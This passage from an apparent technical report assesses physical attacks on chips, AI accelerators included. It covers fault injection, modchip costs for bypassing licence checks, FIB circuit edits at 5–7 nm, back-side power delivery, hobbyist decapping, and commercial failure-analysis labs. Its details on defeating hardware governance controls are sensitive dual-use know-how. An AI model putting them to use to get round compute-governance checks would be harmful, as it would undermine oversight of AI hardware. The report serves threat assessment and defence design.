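| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.8 seconds |
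| 4 | 116 days | 1.6 seconds |

Repeated checks therefore protect very well against an imprecise attacker but poorly against one with a well-calibrated laser. The same is true of proposals for many redundant checks on one AI chip. The faults also may not be independent, since one long disturbance could affect two checks in a row. Hextree produced its double fault on the RP2350 "with reasonable reliability".

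Every important check needs this protection, because an attacker can target the weakest one. In *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, Ledger's laboratory found that the chip's signing code compares its result twice, but the startup code that verifies signatures does not.

Designers can also make it hard for a fault to turn a "no" into a "yes". If 0 means no and 1 means yes, changing one bit is enough. Liu and colleagues give an example with two eight-bit patterns that differ in every bit, so the attacker has to change all eight.

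Random delays are meant to make it harder for the attacker to time the pulse. If a delay spreads the right moment evenly over 100 possible times, the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, falls by a factor of 100, and the average time to success rises by the same factor. This works only if the attacker can't observe the delay. Hextree found that it could measure the RP2350's random delays from outside the chip, and Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use them because they can make an attack easier.

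Manufacturers can add software defences to products already in use. The German government's *A Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers* (BSI, 2023) examined the microcontrollers in security tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, smart locks and payment terminals, and found none with dedicated countermeasures. It recommends software protection as the only option for such products. Liu and colleagues consider software insufficient by itself, and Plin's result supports their view.

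All these defences would work better if attempts were limited. The RP2350 resets after an alarm, so the attacker can try again. If a chip erased its keys after ten alarms, and every failed attempt set one off, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt would have less than a 10% chance per chip. A limit would do little against pulses that the detectors miss, and false alarms would cost the owner money, as they do with shields.

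### Why the attacker has to repeat the fault

A fault normally changes only a passing signal or a bit in temporary memory. The die stays the same, so the chip repeats the check at the next start-up and the attacker has to defeat it again. Plin's debug access lasted until a full reset. A circuit edit is permanent, so the attacker has to make it only once per chip.

An attacker who uses a fault to copy a secret keeps the secret, and one who gains control of the chip may be able to change its permanent settings. But an attacker who runs modified firmware to avoid a licence check would need a new successful fault at every start, because secure boot would otherwise reject the firmware. With 1,000 accelerators that each restart once a month, that would be 12,000 successful faults a year.

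A laser bench would be impractical for injecting a fault into every accelerator in a data centre at each start-up. Game-console pirates used modchips, small circuits that stay attached to the board and inject the fault automatically whenever it starts. Keysight thinks the two voltage attacks on the RP2350, a one-dollar microcontroller, would suit a modchip, and puts the typical price at under $100. At that price, modchips for 1,000 accelerators would cost less than $100,000, or about 0.3% of the price of the accelerators at $30,000 each. A large accelerator might be much harder to disturb reliably than the RP2350, but a voltage fault that worked on it would be more practical at this scale than a far more precise laser attack.

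## How leading-edge manufacturing changes the difficulty

Most of the attacks described so far targeted chips made at the 40-nanometre node or older. The laser experiments on FPGAs went down to 20 nanometres, which is several generations behind the 5-nanometre-class processes used for AI accelerators. The best evidence about newer chips comes from failure-analysis laboratories, which have to open, probe and rewire them to learn why they malfunction.

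In the 5-nanometre generation, the gates of neighbouring transistors are roughly 50 nanometres apart from centre to centre, and the finest wires repeat about every 30 nanometres. Gate spacing has shrunk much more slowly than the node names suggest. An experimental Intel device listed in the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) still has a gate spacing of 45 nanometres. Several other features of leading-edge chips matter as much as size, and some help the attacker.

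| Feature | What gets harder for the attacker | What gets easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finer wires and gates | Imaging, circuit edits and optical probing | Upsetting a memory cell probably takes less charge |
| More than ten wiring layers | Delayering, and reaching low wires from the front | Little |
| Three-dimensional transistors | Optical probing, and edits close to the transistors | Little |
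| Large die | Imaging the whole chip, and cooling it during an attack | Little |
| Flip-chip mounting | Reaching the front side | Reaching the back side, where there is usually no shield |
| Interposers and stacked memory | Opening the package without damage | Probing the wires between dies, which are larger than those inside a die |
| Power wiring on the back side | Nearly all optical attacks | Front-side work, since fewer power wires are in the way |

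### Which side of the die faces up

The wiring faces up in older packages, but most large processors now use flip-chip mounting, in which the die lies face down and solder bumps connect its wiring to the board beneath. Removing the lid exposes the bare back of the die and leaves all the electrical connections in place. A shield in the top wiring layer is on the underside of the die, so it doesn't block an attacker working from the back.

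Flip-chip mounting and silicon's transparency to infrared have helped failure analysts locate faulty circuits on a die, a task called fault isolation, for more than 20 years, according to *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a talk by NVIDIA vice president Chambers. *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable*, a note from the commercial laboratory EAG Laboratories, recommends making many edits from the back side too, because the growing number of metal layers makes low wires hard to reach from the front.

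The rest of an accelerator's package makes access harder. The main die usually sits beside stacks of memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon or other material with wiring that connects them. A 2023 industry roadmap in the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis lists the difficulty of preparing one die in such a package without damaging its neighbours. If the manufacturer stacks another die on top of the logic die, the logic die's back side is no longer exposed.

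Heat is another problem when the attacker needs the chip to run. A large accelerator can draw several hundred watts, and the attacker has to remove its heat sink to reach the silicon. He may be able to reduce the heat by running only the security circuits or running the chip slowly, but that depends on how much of the chip must be active for the operation he wants to observe.

### Work on a chip that is switched off

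Imaging avoids the heat problem because the chip does not need to work. Finer wires and larger dies multiply the microscope time, but as with older chips, an attacker who can first locate the relevant block avoids most of the extra work.

Delayering also leaves less room for error. The 2023 roadmap predicts problems with the fragile insulators, some containing air gaps, around the lowest wires. Another page of the roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis reports that existing electron and ion microscopes can no longer resolve some small features. But that assessment concerns finding tiny defects, which is harder than tracing a wire.

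There is good evidence that industry can delayer and probe 5-nanometre chips. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* lists conference papers from 2021 and 2022 on delayering 5-nanometre devices and measuring them with extremely fine needles. Thermo Fisher sells the instruments, but the papers were on a real process. This kind of probing measures individual transistors after the wiring above them has been removed, so it can't record a key passing along a bus, as microprobing can on a running chip.

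Reading a permanent memory with the power off may therefore be the invasive attack that new manufacturing hinders least, because the attacker doesn't have to cool the chip, keep it working or time a measurement to a changing signal. IOActive's antifuse result was at 40 nanometres, and whether it extends to the three-dimensional transistors of newer chips is still a guess. Even so, relying on a small process node to protect a stored key would be unwise.

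### What light can still resolve

An optical attack on a running chip has a physical limit. Two points of light merge into one when they are closer together than about

d = λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A lens in air can't have an NA above 1. A solid immersion lens, pressed against the silicon, can reach about 3 because light has a much shorter wavelength inside silicon.

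Infrared light at 1,064 nanometres passes through silicon well enough for this work. With a numerical aperture (NA) of 3, it can resolve distances down to 1,064 / 6, or about 177 nanometres. Gates 50 nanometres apart are much too close together to resolve, and the spot covers three or four of them. Chambers shows an advanced graphics processor imaged with an NA of 3.3, which lowers the limit to 161 nanometres. Light at 785 nanometres would lower it to 131 nanometres with an NA of 3, but silicon absorbs much more of this light, so the laboratory has to thin the die further. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026), engineers often choose the wavelength based on thinning and heat.

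Despite this limit, a laser can still pick up the signal of one transistor if its neighbours are quiet or switch at other times, and Chambers calls probing at 1,064 nanometres "still very useful". Working out which transistor the signal came from is harder. *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, reports that although they had the chip's layout, lining up the optical image with it already reduced their productivity at 5 nanometres, and that the problem is significantly worse at 3.

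Leading-edge manufacturing hampers watching transistors glow, as Plin did on the RP2350, more than it hampers laser probing. The fault-isolation pages of the 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis give a resolution limit of about 240 nanometres for imaging the glow, because the useful light has wavelengths above 1,200 nanometres. Lower supply voltages shift the glow to longer infrared wavelengths. In the newest transistors, a metal gate also surrounds the channel, the part that carries the current, and hides it from view. According to the roadmap, laser methods should still work on these transistors because light can reach their two ends.

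An ordinary SRAM cell in the 5-nanometre generation covers about 0.02 square micrometres. A square of that area is about 140 nanometres wide, smaller than the 177-nanometre limit. The laser-heating attack on battery-backed memory needed cells at least half a micrometre across, so it should not work on ordinary SRAM in such a chip. But key memory may not be ordinary SRAM, and a designer who made its cells as large as those in the 20-nanometre FPGA would lose most of the protection.

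Fault injection needs less precision than reading. A laser spot one micrometre wide covers about 20 gates in a row at 50-nanometre spacing, so setting one chosen bit becomes difficult. Corrupting an instruction may not become difficult, since many different errors can do it. Voltage faults don't depend on optics, and the size of the power supply and the complexity of the chip probably matter more for them than the process node.

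### The margin for a circuit edit

An edit that touches the wrong wire usually fails. Greenzweig, Drezner and colleagues, in *Focused ion beam nano-trench shape dependence on target material*, an Intel study, state the requirement for connecting to a buried wire: the sides of the new vertical connection must not stick out past the wire's edges. If the wire has width w and the hole has width h, the operator can miss the centre by at most

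m = (w − h) / 2

At the 28-nanometre node, the finest wires are about 45 nanometres wide, so a 30-nanometre hole leaves a margin of 7.5 nanometres on each side. If the wires on a 5-nanometre-class chip are about 15 nanometres wide, even a 10-nanometre hole leaves only 2.5 nanometres on each side.

Commercial laboratories describe much wider holes. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) gives a minimum width of 100 nanometres and a maximum depth of 20 times the width. A hole of the minimum width would span at least three of the finest wires on a 5-nanometre-class chip and be at most 2 micrometres deep. In the 32-nanometre layout that Wang and colleagues studied, the lowest wires were 2.9 micrometres below the sixth layer. EAG says that a direct hole can't reach the target in most 20- and 28-nanometre designs either, and that its operators use special techniques to reach it.

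An attacker doesn't always need to reach the finest wires, because signals that cross a large part of the die usually travel in the wider wires near the top of the stack. A designer can counter this by keeping a security circuit's important connections short and in the lower layers. An attacker who comes in from the back side reaches those layers before the upper ones, but the transistors are in the way, and damaging them can change how the circuit behaves.

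### The dispute over edits below 7 nanometres

Some governance researchers treat small feature size as a defence in itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits on each accelerator. He argues that attackers couldn't simply edit these circuits out, partly because features below about 7 nanometres are too small for the most common editing tools, which use gallium beams, to resolve. However, EAG reported in a 2020 note that it had successfully edited circuits "at the 7nm scale" for customers still developing their chips.

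Part of the disagreement is about the word "resolution", which can mean the finest detail a machine can image or the width of the hole it cuts. Neither meaning implies a sharp cut-off at 7 nanometres. Thermo Fisher Scientific specifies an image resolution of 3.5 nanometres for one of its circuit-edit machines and 2.5 for another. Nothing an attacker would want to cut on a 5-nanometre-class chip is that small. Even the gates of the newest transistors are about 10 nanometres long, according to the 2023 roadmap's pages on transistors in Electronic Device Failure Analysis. If EAG's 100-nanometre holes are typical, the tools were already too coarse for the finest wires on 28-nanometre chips, yet laboratories were selling edits on those chips.

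Petrie cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper by engineers from Intel and the instrument company Fibics on the limits of ion beams at the 14-nanometre node. The paper shows that people who edit chips for a living were already running into trouble at that node. It is ten years old and predates the newer machines, so it can't establish what happens below 7 nanometres.

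An older estimate adds support to his concern. In *Novel Pulsed Spot Milling Technique to Extend Gallium Ion Beam Technology*, Scott, Lundquist and Malik expected that processes more advanced than 32 nanometres, with wires repeating at intervals of less than 100 nanometres, would need a beam spot under 5 nanometres. If the same proportion holds, wires that repeat every 30 nanometres need a spot of about 1.5 nanometres, which is finer than the better of Thermo Fisher's two specifications.

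Gallium is still the most widely used source for focused ion beams, but instruments that produce helium or neon ions achieve the highest resolution (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023, *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies*). Their emitter ends in a tip of three atoms. The user has to form this tip, and it lasts from a few days to a few weeks. The helium and neon beams can also leave bubbles and deep damage in the material. An attacker with a large budget could use one of these instruments for the last, finest step of an edit and gallium for the rest.

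EAG's claim also has weaknesses. The note is marketing for the circuit edits the company sells. EAG advertises "single digit" nanometres in the title but names only one such node, 7, and gives no success rate. The figures for the smallest hole are the same as in the company's older note about 28-nanometre chips. EAG also makes the claim conditional on the operator finding a spot with suitable geometry and clearances, so it could be true even if edits worked on a few convenient wires and failed on most others.

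The best test would be papers from people who neither sell edits nor propose governance features, but there are few of them. ASM International's *FIB Circuit Edit* (2024) lists a session at the main American failure-analysis conference that had one talk, on delayering from the back side. The contents of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) include a circuit-editing paper on package wiring. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a tutorial at the same event, describes editing as well established but doesn't name a process node. Companies have little reason to publish edits to unreleased products, so the scarcity of papers is weak evidence either way.

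Chip designers still plan to use the technique. In *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* (Haimson), a failure analyst at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, presents back-side editing for advanced nodes, in partnership with Thermo Fisher. Chambers expects fault isolation on future chips to depend heavily on FIB work. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) covers where to open holes in chips with more than ten front-side metal layers. Opening a hole to observe a wire is easier than rewiring it, but both require reaching the right place without breaking the chip.

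On this evidence, the claim that gallium beams can't edit chips below 7 nanometres is too strong. The designers' own contractors have probably made successful edits at 7 nanometres, and probably some at 5. There is no public success rate for either. Akerson, who works for Thermo Fisher and has reason to be encouraging, tells newcomers in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (2023) that even experts don't succeed every time.

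### What the designer's layout files contribute

Every commercial claim about single-digit-nanometre edits concerns work done for the chip's designer, who supplies layout files giving the exact shape and position of everything on every layer. The operator matches a few visible features to the layout, and the machine then steers to the hidden wire.

Alignment is critical when editing recent chips. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that on chips with finned transistors, the operator has to open a window and match the exposed structures to the layout before cutting. Otherwise, the edit may be in the wrong place and ruin the device.

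The files also help before the machine is switched on. A signal may run a long way through several layers, and the designer can search its whole length for the spot with the fewest obstacles. The 2026 paper on access points describes doing this with simulation and data from the chip's built-in test circuits. The designer knows what the signal does, has test programs that immediately show whether the edit worked, and can usually get more samples. Designers can prepare chips for edits, and Chambers asks them to add "signal risers", which would bring buried signals within a laboratory's reach.

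An outsider has to replace all of this with a netlist and a map recovered from other samples. The tests of image-recognition software showed that such a map contains errors, and delayering can also stretch or tilt it. A margin of 2.5 nanometres is half a pixel in an image with 5-nanometre pixels. The outsider would need sharper images of the target area than of the rest, and would then have to find the same area on an intact chip, where the upper layers hide it.

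The edit may still be possible without the files. The map needs to be accurate only near the target, because the operator can align on nearby features. An attacker could spend weeks getting that small area right, and could practise on spare chips. But EAG had the drawings and the customer's help, so its result provides little evidence of how often someone with a reconstructed map would succeed. An attacker who obtains the files no longer has this disadvantage, which is one reason theft and access to insiders matter so much for state laboratories.

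### Power wiring on the back side

The next change in manufacturing blocks the view through the silicon. Until recently, the wires that supply power shared the front of the die with the signal wires, but chipmakers are now moving them to the back, directly beneath the transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has put its version, PowerVia, into production with its 18A process. TSMC's first process with back-side power is A16, and VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists its mass production as planned for the fourth quarter of 2026. Accelerators made on 5-nanometre-class processes and already in data centres don't have this wiring, so any protection it gives will apply only to later chips.

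Metal on both sides of the transistors blocks incoming laser light and the light the transistors emit. Thinning the back would destroy the power connections. In 2023 the industry roadmap identified circuit edit as the technique this design is likely to hinder most, because the power wiring blocks the usual route from the back.

Chambers's diagram also shows a different package arrangement, in which the power wiring and external connections face down and the signal wiring faces up beneath a supporting layer of silicon. The attacker is therefore back on the front side, where an active shield would be in the way. Shields lost much of their value with flip-chip mounting, and the new arrangement could restore some of it if designers include them. The power wiring blocks the view, but it isn't an active shield because nothing monitors it for damage unless the designer adds a sensor.

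Manufacturers can't debug their own products without some way of seeing inside, so they are developing replacements.

| Method | What laboratories have shown | Main difficulty for an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron-beam probing | Use on a TSMC A16 device | Needs a hole to each signal, and a running chip cooled in a vacuum |
| Thermal imaging | Location of a fault in a 2-nanometre chip | Shows where a circuit is, not the bits it handles |
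| Focused X-rays | Location of a fault to within a micrometre | Slows circuits down lastingly instead of causing a brief error |

The A16 work is a poster from TSMC and Thermo Fisher, *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025). *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) covers the thermal camera. This work suggests that the method Saß and colleagues used to locate circuits on an Intel chipset will outlast the optical methods. In the X-ray study, *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026), the beam was about 1.6 micrometres wide and could affect a working die through another die stacked on top, though this took longer. Senger, Posada and colleagues (2025) report in *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* that Intel has also built a complete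 fault-isolation procedure for chips with back-side power.

For now these methods are confined to chipmakers and their suppliers, and several need test equipment docked to a vacuum chamber or enclosed in an X-ray shield. Lasers and FIBs also began as specialised industrial tools, and attackers later rented or bought them. Back-side power is likely to delay outsiders by years, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

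Designers may also make such chips easier to access so that they can be debugged. The engineers at the 2025 user group discussed building chips with probing in mind, and argued over "controlled override paths" that would let a laboratory switch off security firmware during failure analysis. Such an override would help an attacker more than a better microscope would, so it would have to be protected at least as well as the firmware it switches off.

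## What hobbyists already do

Hobbyists have been opening chips at home for years, and they publish their methods, software and results. Few private individuals could use the instruments that chipmakers need for their newest products, but anyone assessing how well a chip is protected should assume that every attacker can do at least what these hobbyists do.

### The people and their equipment

Many hobbyists want to preserve old technology. Nobody makes replacements for the custom chips in a 1980s arcade machine or synthesizer, and people who write emulators (programs that imitate old hardware) need the code inside them. Others collect processors or like photographing them.

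Siliconpr0n, a wiki and image archive, documents how to open chips, recover netlists and get round chip protection. Zeptobars has a long-running series of "weekend" die photographs. Richard (2019) started a how-to thread, *Decapping and Chip-Documentation*, on an electronics forum. It has had over 130,000 views, and one of the first replies is from someone who had ruined many dies by overheating them. Groups that open chips for emulation projects often rely on donations, according to the Emulation General Wiki.

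The basic equipment is an optical microscope with a camera. Ken Shirriff, one of the best-known hobbyists, stitches his photographs together with a free program called Hugin, according to Hackaday's *Ken Shirriff Chats About a Whole World of Chip Decapping* (2018). People who don't want to handle acid can pay a company to open the package. A commenter under Hackaday's *8008 Exposed* (2016) paid $136 to have two chips opened.

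Hobbyists can also get electron microscopes, though with more trouble. *My Scanning Electron Microscope* (2018) describes a search of several years that ended with the purchase of a 1986 Zeiss at a bankruptcy auction for about €4,500. In the forum thread *How does one aqcuire a scanning electron microscope (SEM)?*, one poster found a used Philips for €24,900 but realised it would fill his garage, and noted that a machine that old takes a lot of work to keep running. Building one is possible but not very useful for chips. Popular Science's *You Built What?!* reports on a home-made instrument that cost $1,500, took 100 hours of work and magnified about 50 times.

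A nearby university is usually a better option. UNC Charlotte's *Scanning Electron Microscopy* lists a microscope with a resolution of 3 nanometres at $48 an hour for outside users who operate it themselves, after $188 of training. Ten hours would cost $668, including the training. Students may get access more easily. MIT DMSE Breakerspace's *Thermo Fisher Phenom Scanning Electron Microscopes (SEM)* describes two small instruments that can resolve features of about 100 nanometres, in a laboratory open to all MIT undergraduates.

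### Recovering code from old chips

Hobbyists have had the most success with mask ROM, because its bits are visible. In 2016 a group called CAPS0ff recovered the sound code of four arcade games. The code was in a locked microcontroller, and opening the chip was the only way to get it. Hackaday's *Extracting Sounds With Acid and UV* (2016) reports that this followed three decades of fruitless efforts. CAPS0ff (2017) then photographed the startup code of another microcontroller to look for test modes that might let them read its main memory electrically.

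Free software now automates much of the once slow work of turning a photograph of a chip's memory into usable code. Goodspeed's *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* describes a program in which the user draws lines along the rows and columns of the memory. The program measures the brightness at each crossing to decide whether the bit is a 0 or a 1, and flags likely mistakes, such as rows of different lengths. An early version took 20 minutes to put 100,000 bits into rows, while the finished one handles several hundred thousand almost instantly.

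The bits then have to be put in the right order, since chips rarely store them in the order the processor reads them. An older free program tries many arrangements until the result matches a pattern the user expects, and Goodspeed found that it worked for roughly half of the chips. *A Disassembler for ROM Recovery* (Goodspeed, 2025) presents software that scores each arrangement by how much it looks like real program code.

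One of Goodspeed's examples is the ROM of Nintendo's Game Boy, which he photographed in his home laboratory. His tool's documentation also points to a complete copy of the ROM from the MYK82. Goodspeed describes this chip as the successor to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s. The MYK82's ROM is mask ROM, so the copy shouldn't contain any individual device's keys.

The work log in Bosch, *Pentium II Microcode*, is the most detailed record of the effort involved. Microcode is a processor's internal program for carrying out its instructions. In 2020 Peter Bosch spent nine days writing image-recognition software and two days using it to read about 100,000 bits from another enthusiast's photographs. Reading the main microcode memory was slower. His software made only 10 to 20 mistakes in a block of more than 50,000 bits, but he checked every bit by hand because he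 needed an error-free copy to understand an undocumented language. Each sixth of the memory took him six to eight hours, or 36 to 48 hours in total.

Reading the bits was still easier than interpreting them. Bosch spent months working out how the wiring reordered them on the way to the processor, and made much faster progress after he found an early Intel manual that listed some of the microcode. Shirriff studied the original Pentium in *Notes on the Pentium's microcode circuitry* (2025). In a discussion of that article, he called extracting its microcode from photographs "straightforward (but tedious)" and said the hard part was finding out what the bits meant.

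Hobbyists have decoded the microcode of the Intel 80386, a processor from 1985. gloriouscow announced this and said that another hobbyist had used the microcode in 2026 to build a working version of the processor, which can run the game DOOM.

### Rebuilding circuits

Recovering a circuit takes more work than reading a memory, because every wire matters and there is no regular grid for software to follow. Giulio Zausa, a graphics programmer, did it to learn how a 1986 synthesizer worked. Tracing the wires by hand in a drawing program took him two weeks of full days. He presented the result in *Proprietary silicon ICs and dubious marketing claims?* (2024), a talk at the hacker conference 38C3.

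A year later he had moved on to a custom chip that Toshiba made for Roland in 1995, with too many wires to trace by hand. CCC's *From Silicon to Darude Sand-storm* explains how he and his collaborators reverse-engineered it. Software recognised the standard cells in the photographs, and the team sent random data to a working chip through its test functions to see how its registers behaved. The team says the electrical tests helped more than the photographs did. The resulting emulator reproduces the chip's output bit for bit.

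### Photographs of modern processors

Hobbyists also photograph the newest chips. PC Gamer's *We can't buy an Nvidia RTX 3090* shows infrared pictures that an enthusiast known as Fritzchens Fritz took of a leading graphics processor in 2020. In January 2025 another enthusiast, Kurnalsalts, published a die photograph of NVIDIA's GB202, the processor in the RTX 5090 gaming card. The GB202 has 92 billion transistors and is made on a 4-nanometre process. The general manager of Asus in China supplied the chip. According to PC Gamer's *This spectacular GB202 die shot shows just how massive Nvidia's RTX 5090*, such pictures usually take many failed attempts, and this one meant sacrificing a card worth over $2,000.

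These photographs show only the large structures on a chip. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed* (2025) reports that analysts could identify the 12 processing clusters, the large cache and the memory controllers. Each of these is millimetres or a large fraction of a millimetre across. The transistors are far too small to show up, so nobody could recover a netlist from such a picture.

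In January 2026 a collector stitched together 216 microscope pictures of Intel's 8008, a processor from 1972. Its features are 10 micrometres wide, 50 times the 200-nanometre limit of an optical microscope, so "light microscopy is still feasible", as he told Tom's Hardware.

### Zonenberg's first circuit edits

Andrew Zonenberg, who later led the antifuse attack on the RP2350, first used a FIB while teaching a course on hardware reverse engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York. He wanted to show his students a circuit edit combined with microprobing. His two blog posts from March 2014 are valuable because he reports what went wrong.

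Zonenberg chose a programmable logic chip with four metal layers, made at the 180-nanometre node. Each chip cost $1.25, so he could afford to destroy plenty, as he wrote in *Getting my feet wet with invasive attacks* (2014). A friend polished samples down to each layer and sent them to him for imaging in an electron microscope. He then traced by hand the part of the circuit he needed. He considered defeating the chip's read protection but decided that reading a signal from inside the running chip would be easier.

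The rest of the story is in *Getting my feet wet with invasive attacks, part 2* (2014).

| Chip | Who ran the FIB | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A staff expert, while Zonenberg watched | Dead |
| Second | Probably the same expert | Dead |
| Third | Zonenberg, after a training session | Worked, but the new metal pad was too thin for the needle |
| Fourth | Zonenberg | Worked, and he read the signal |

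The university's expert wouldn't let a beginner touch the machine, which is reasonable when a mistake can damage a $10,000 part. But the expert had little experience with circuit edits, because almost all of the laboratory's FIB work was measurement and failure analysis. From the current the dead chips drew, Zonenberg worked out that a routine cleaning step after the ion beam work had destroyed the circuits behind the pins. The beam itself probably hadn't caused the damage. He then got trained on a second FIB, whose staff let students use it themselves, and he skipped the cleaning step.

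The project took about three months alongside his other work. A university gave him access to two FIBs, electron microscopes, a probing station and people who could train him, none of which he would have had at home. It had no tested procedure for editing a live chip, so he had to develop one.

It was also an easy target. The wire was in the top metal layer, there was no shield, and Zonenberg had programmed the chip himself to send a slow, regular signal along it, so he knew what to look for. He wrote in the comments on Hackaday's *Editing Circuits with Focused Ion Beams* (2014) that he wasn't defeating any unusual tamper protection and that others, including Tarnovsky, had done much more sophisticated work. By the following year he was working for IOActive (Zonenberg, *From Silicon to Compiler*, 2015), and he was a professional when he published the antifuse attack a decade later.

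### Where amateur work stops

Hobbyists can rent an electron microscope and see fairly small features, so removing a chip's layers evenly is a bigger obstacle than the price of the microscope. Bosch said his main problem was that he could not do this consistently. On a 350-nanometre Pentium II, he could take off most of the top metal layer, but going further began to damage the sample. He later removed three layers from another sample, though not very evenly. A leading-edge accelerator has more than ten layers, and the lower ones are far thinner.

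Imaging time would also limit hobbyists. At 10 million pixels per second and 5 nanometres per pixel, a microscope covers about 9 square millimetres of one layer in ten hours. That would be enough for a small security block, but an attacker needs to image many layers, and an old general-purpose microscope would probably be much slower or less sharp.

Microprobing at home is limited to large, exposed wires. In his course lecture *Invasive attacks*, Zonenberg warns that the quality of the needle positioners matters and complains of "horrible backlash" on his own cheap ones. None of the accounts of these projects describes getting through an active shield. That doesn't prove no hobbyist could, but shields have stopped people with better equipment, and learning to get through one means ruining chips.

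The cost of ruined chips may be the hardest limit for hobbyists to overcome. Zonenberg's three unsuccessful chips cost him a few dollars. A hobbyist who ruined three accelerators at $30,000 each would lose $90,000 before the first success, which would read one signal on one chip. Accelerators that have already failed would be no use for practising live edits.

Most hobby projects need to succeed only once. An archivist who recovers a game's code can share it with everyone, so they have no reason to develop a procedure that works on many more chips. Cheap fault attacks, including those that use self-built laser benches, are an exception because hobbyists can repeat them on other chips once somebody has found the right settings.

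### Whether amateurs are catching up

Software is improving quickly. For years the best-known free program for recovering circuits was Degate, which its author developed for his thesis between 2008 and 2011. A user who tried it in 2016 reported on Siliconpr0n that it crashed before he got any results. In June 2026, Giulio Zausa's *MMO-CHIP* presented a free tool that he says can take someone from microscope pictures to a working circuit description in under an hour. It works out the function of a logic gate from a rough tracing. Halfacree reports in *Giulio Zausa's MMO-CHIP Makes Reverse Engineering Old Silicon Chips a Multiplayer Game* that several people can work on the same chip through a web browser and that machine learning can find wires and vias.

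Going from two weeks to an hour would be more than a hundredfold speed-up, but Zausa doesn't say that both figures are for the same chip. The tool is also meant for old custom chips, and somebody still has to open the chip and take good pictures. Even so, he went from a 1986 chip to a 1995 one in about a year, mostly through automation and electrical tests, though the newer chip was still 30 years old.

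Karadağ and colleagues argue that hardware reverse engineering lacks the broad hobbyist community that develops tools and shares knowledge in software reverse engineering. This description fits netlist recovery, their subject, but not die photography or mask ROM. Zausa's tool, which appeared after their last search for papers, is the kind of contribution they found missing. In April 2026 the hardware designer behind *Name that Ware, April 2026* (2026) still described chip reading as not a widespread skill, and began teaching it with infrared pictures of a chip whose packaging makes it easy to photograph that way. The trading firm Jane Street published *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC?* in 2026, a public puzzle in which solvers work out what a chip does from its complete layout, so they can practise the analysis without a laboratory.

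AI probably helps amateurs most with this analysis, because the analysis needs only a computer. A hobbyist with electron-microscope pictures can use the wire-recognition model from Gehrmann and colleagues without assembling a training set. A language model that can read a netlist or an unknown instruction set would help with what Shirriff calls the hard part. How much it would help is still a guess, because the published hobby projects describe using image recognition and statistics more than language models.

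The physical work shows much less sign of progress. Lasers for fault injection have become much cheaper, but FIB rental hasn't, and the scattered prices for old electron microscopes don't show a trend. A hobbyist in 2026 can therefore analyse a set of chip images much faster than in 2020, but still has few ways to get such images from a leading-edge chip unless somebody with a better laboratory publishes them.

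## Commercial laboratories and criminals who buy or build the same skills

Most laboratories that can image or rewire a leading-edge chip work for chipmakers. Many sell their services openly, so an attacker with money may be able to hire the equipment and skills that hobbyists lack.

### Why chipmakers pay for this work

Circuit edits save chipmakers a lot of money by letting engineers test the fix for a design error before they pay for new masks (the patterns used in manufacturing) and new chips. EAG puts the usual cost of a new lot of wafers at $5 million to $10 million and the wait at six to eight weeks. A FIB operator can make the same fix on an existing chip in hours, for hundreds or thousands of dollars. These figures date from the time of 28- and 20-nanometre chips. Masks for newer nodes cost more, so edits probably save more now.

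EAG says a laboratory can repeat a successful edit on a handful or tens of chips, so that test teams and customers can start work before the corrected wafers arrive. Chipmakers have little reason to order a thousand edited chips, because by then the factory can supply corrected ones. An attacker who wanted a thousand would be asking for something commercial laboratories don't normally do.

Chipmakers also open chips to find manufacturing defects and to learn why customers' chips failed. Companies that suspect patent infringement often have to open a rival's chip to prove it contains their invention. American law has explicitly allowed people to copy a chip's layout for analysis since 1984, and European law has a similar exception. Other laws may forbid bypassing the protection on a copyrighted program or using a stolen key, but owning the instruments used to open and study chips is legal.

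A FIB suitable for circuit edits can cost $1 million or more, according to EAG, and few small or medium-sized chip companies can afford one or find experienced people to run it. Larger companies with their own machines also send their hardest jobs to outside laboratories. These laboratories therefore get far more practice than most FIB owners, including university laboratories like the one that ruined Zonenberg's first chip.

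### Three kinds of firm

| Kind of firm | Usual customers | What it sells | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teardown | Competitors, investors, patent lawyers | Reports on what a chip contains and how it was made | TechInsights |
| Failure analysis | Chip designers and manufacturers | Opening, delayering, imaging, probing and circuit edits | EAG |
| Security evaluation | Makers of smartcards and security chips | Attempts to break the customer's own product | SGS Brightsight, TÜVIT, CEA-Leti |

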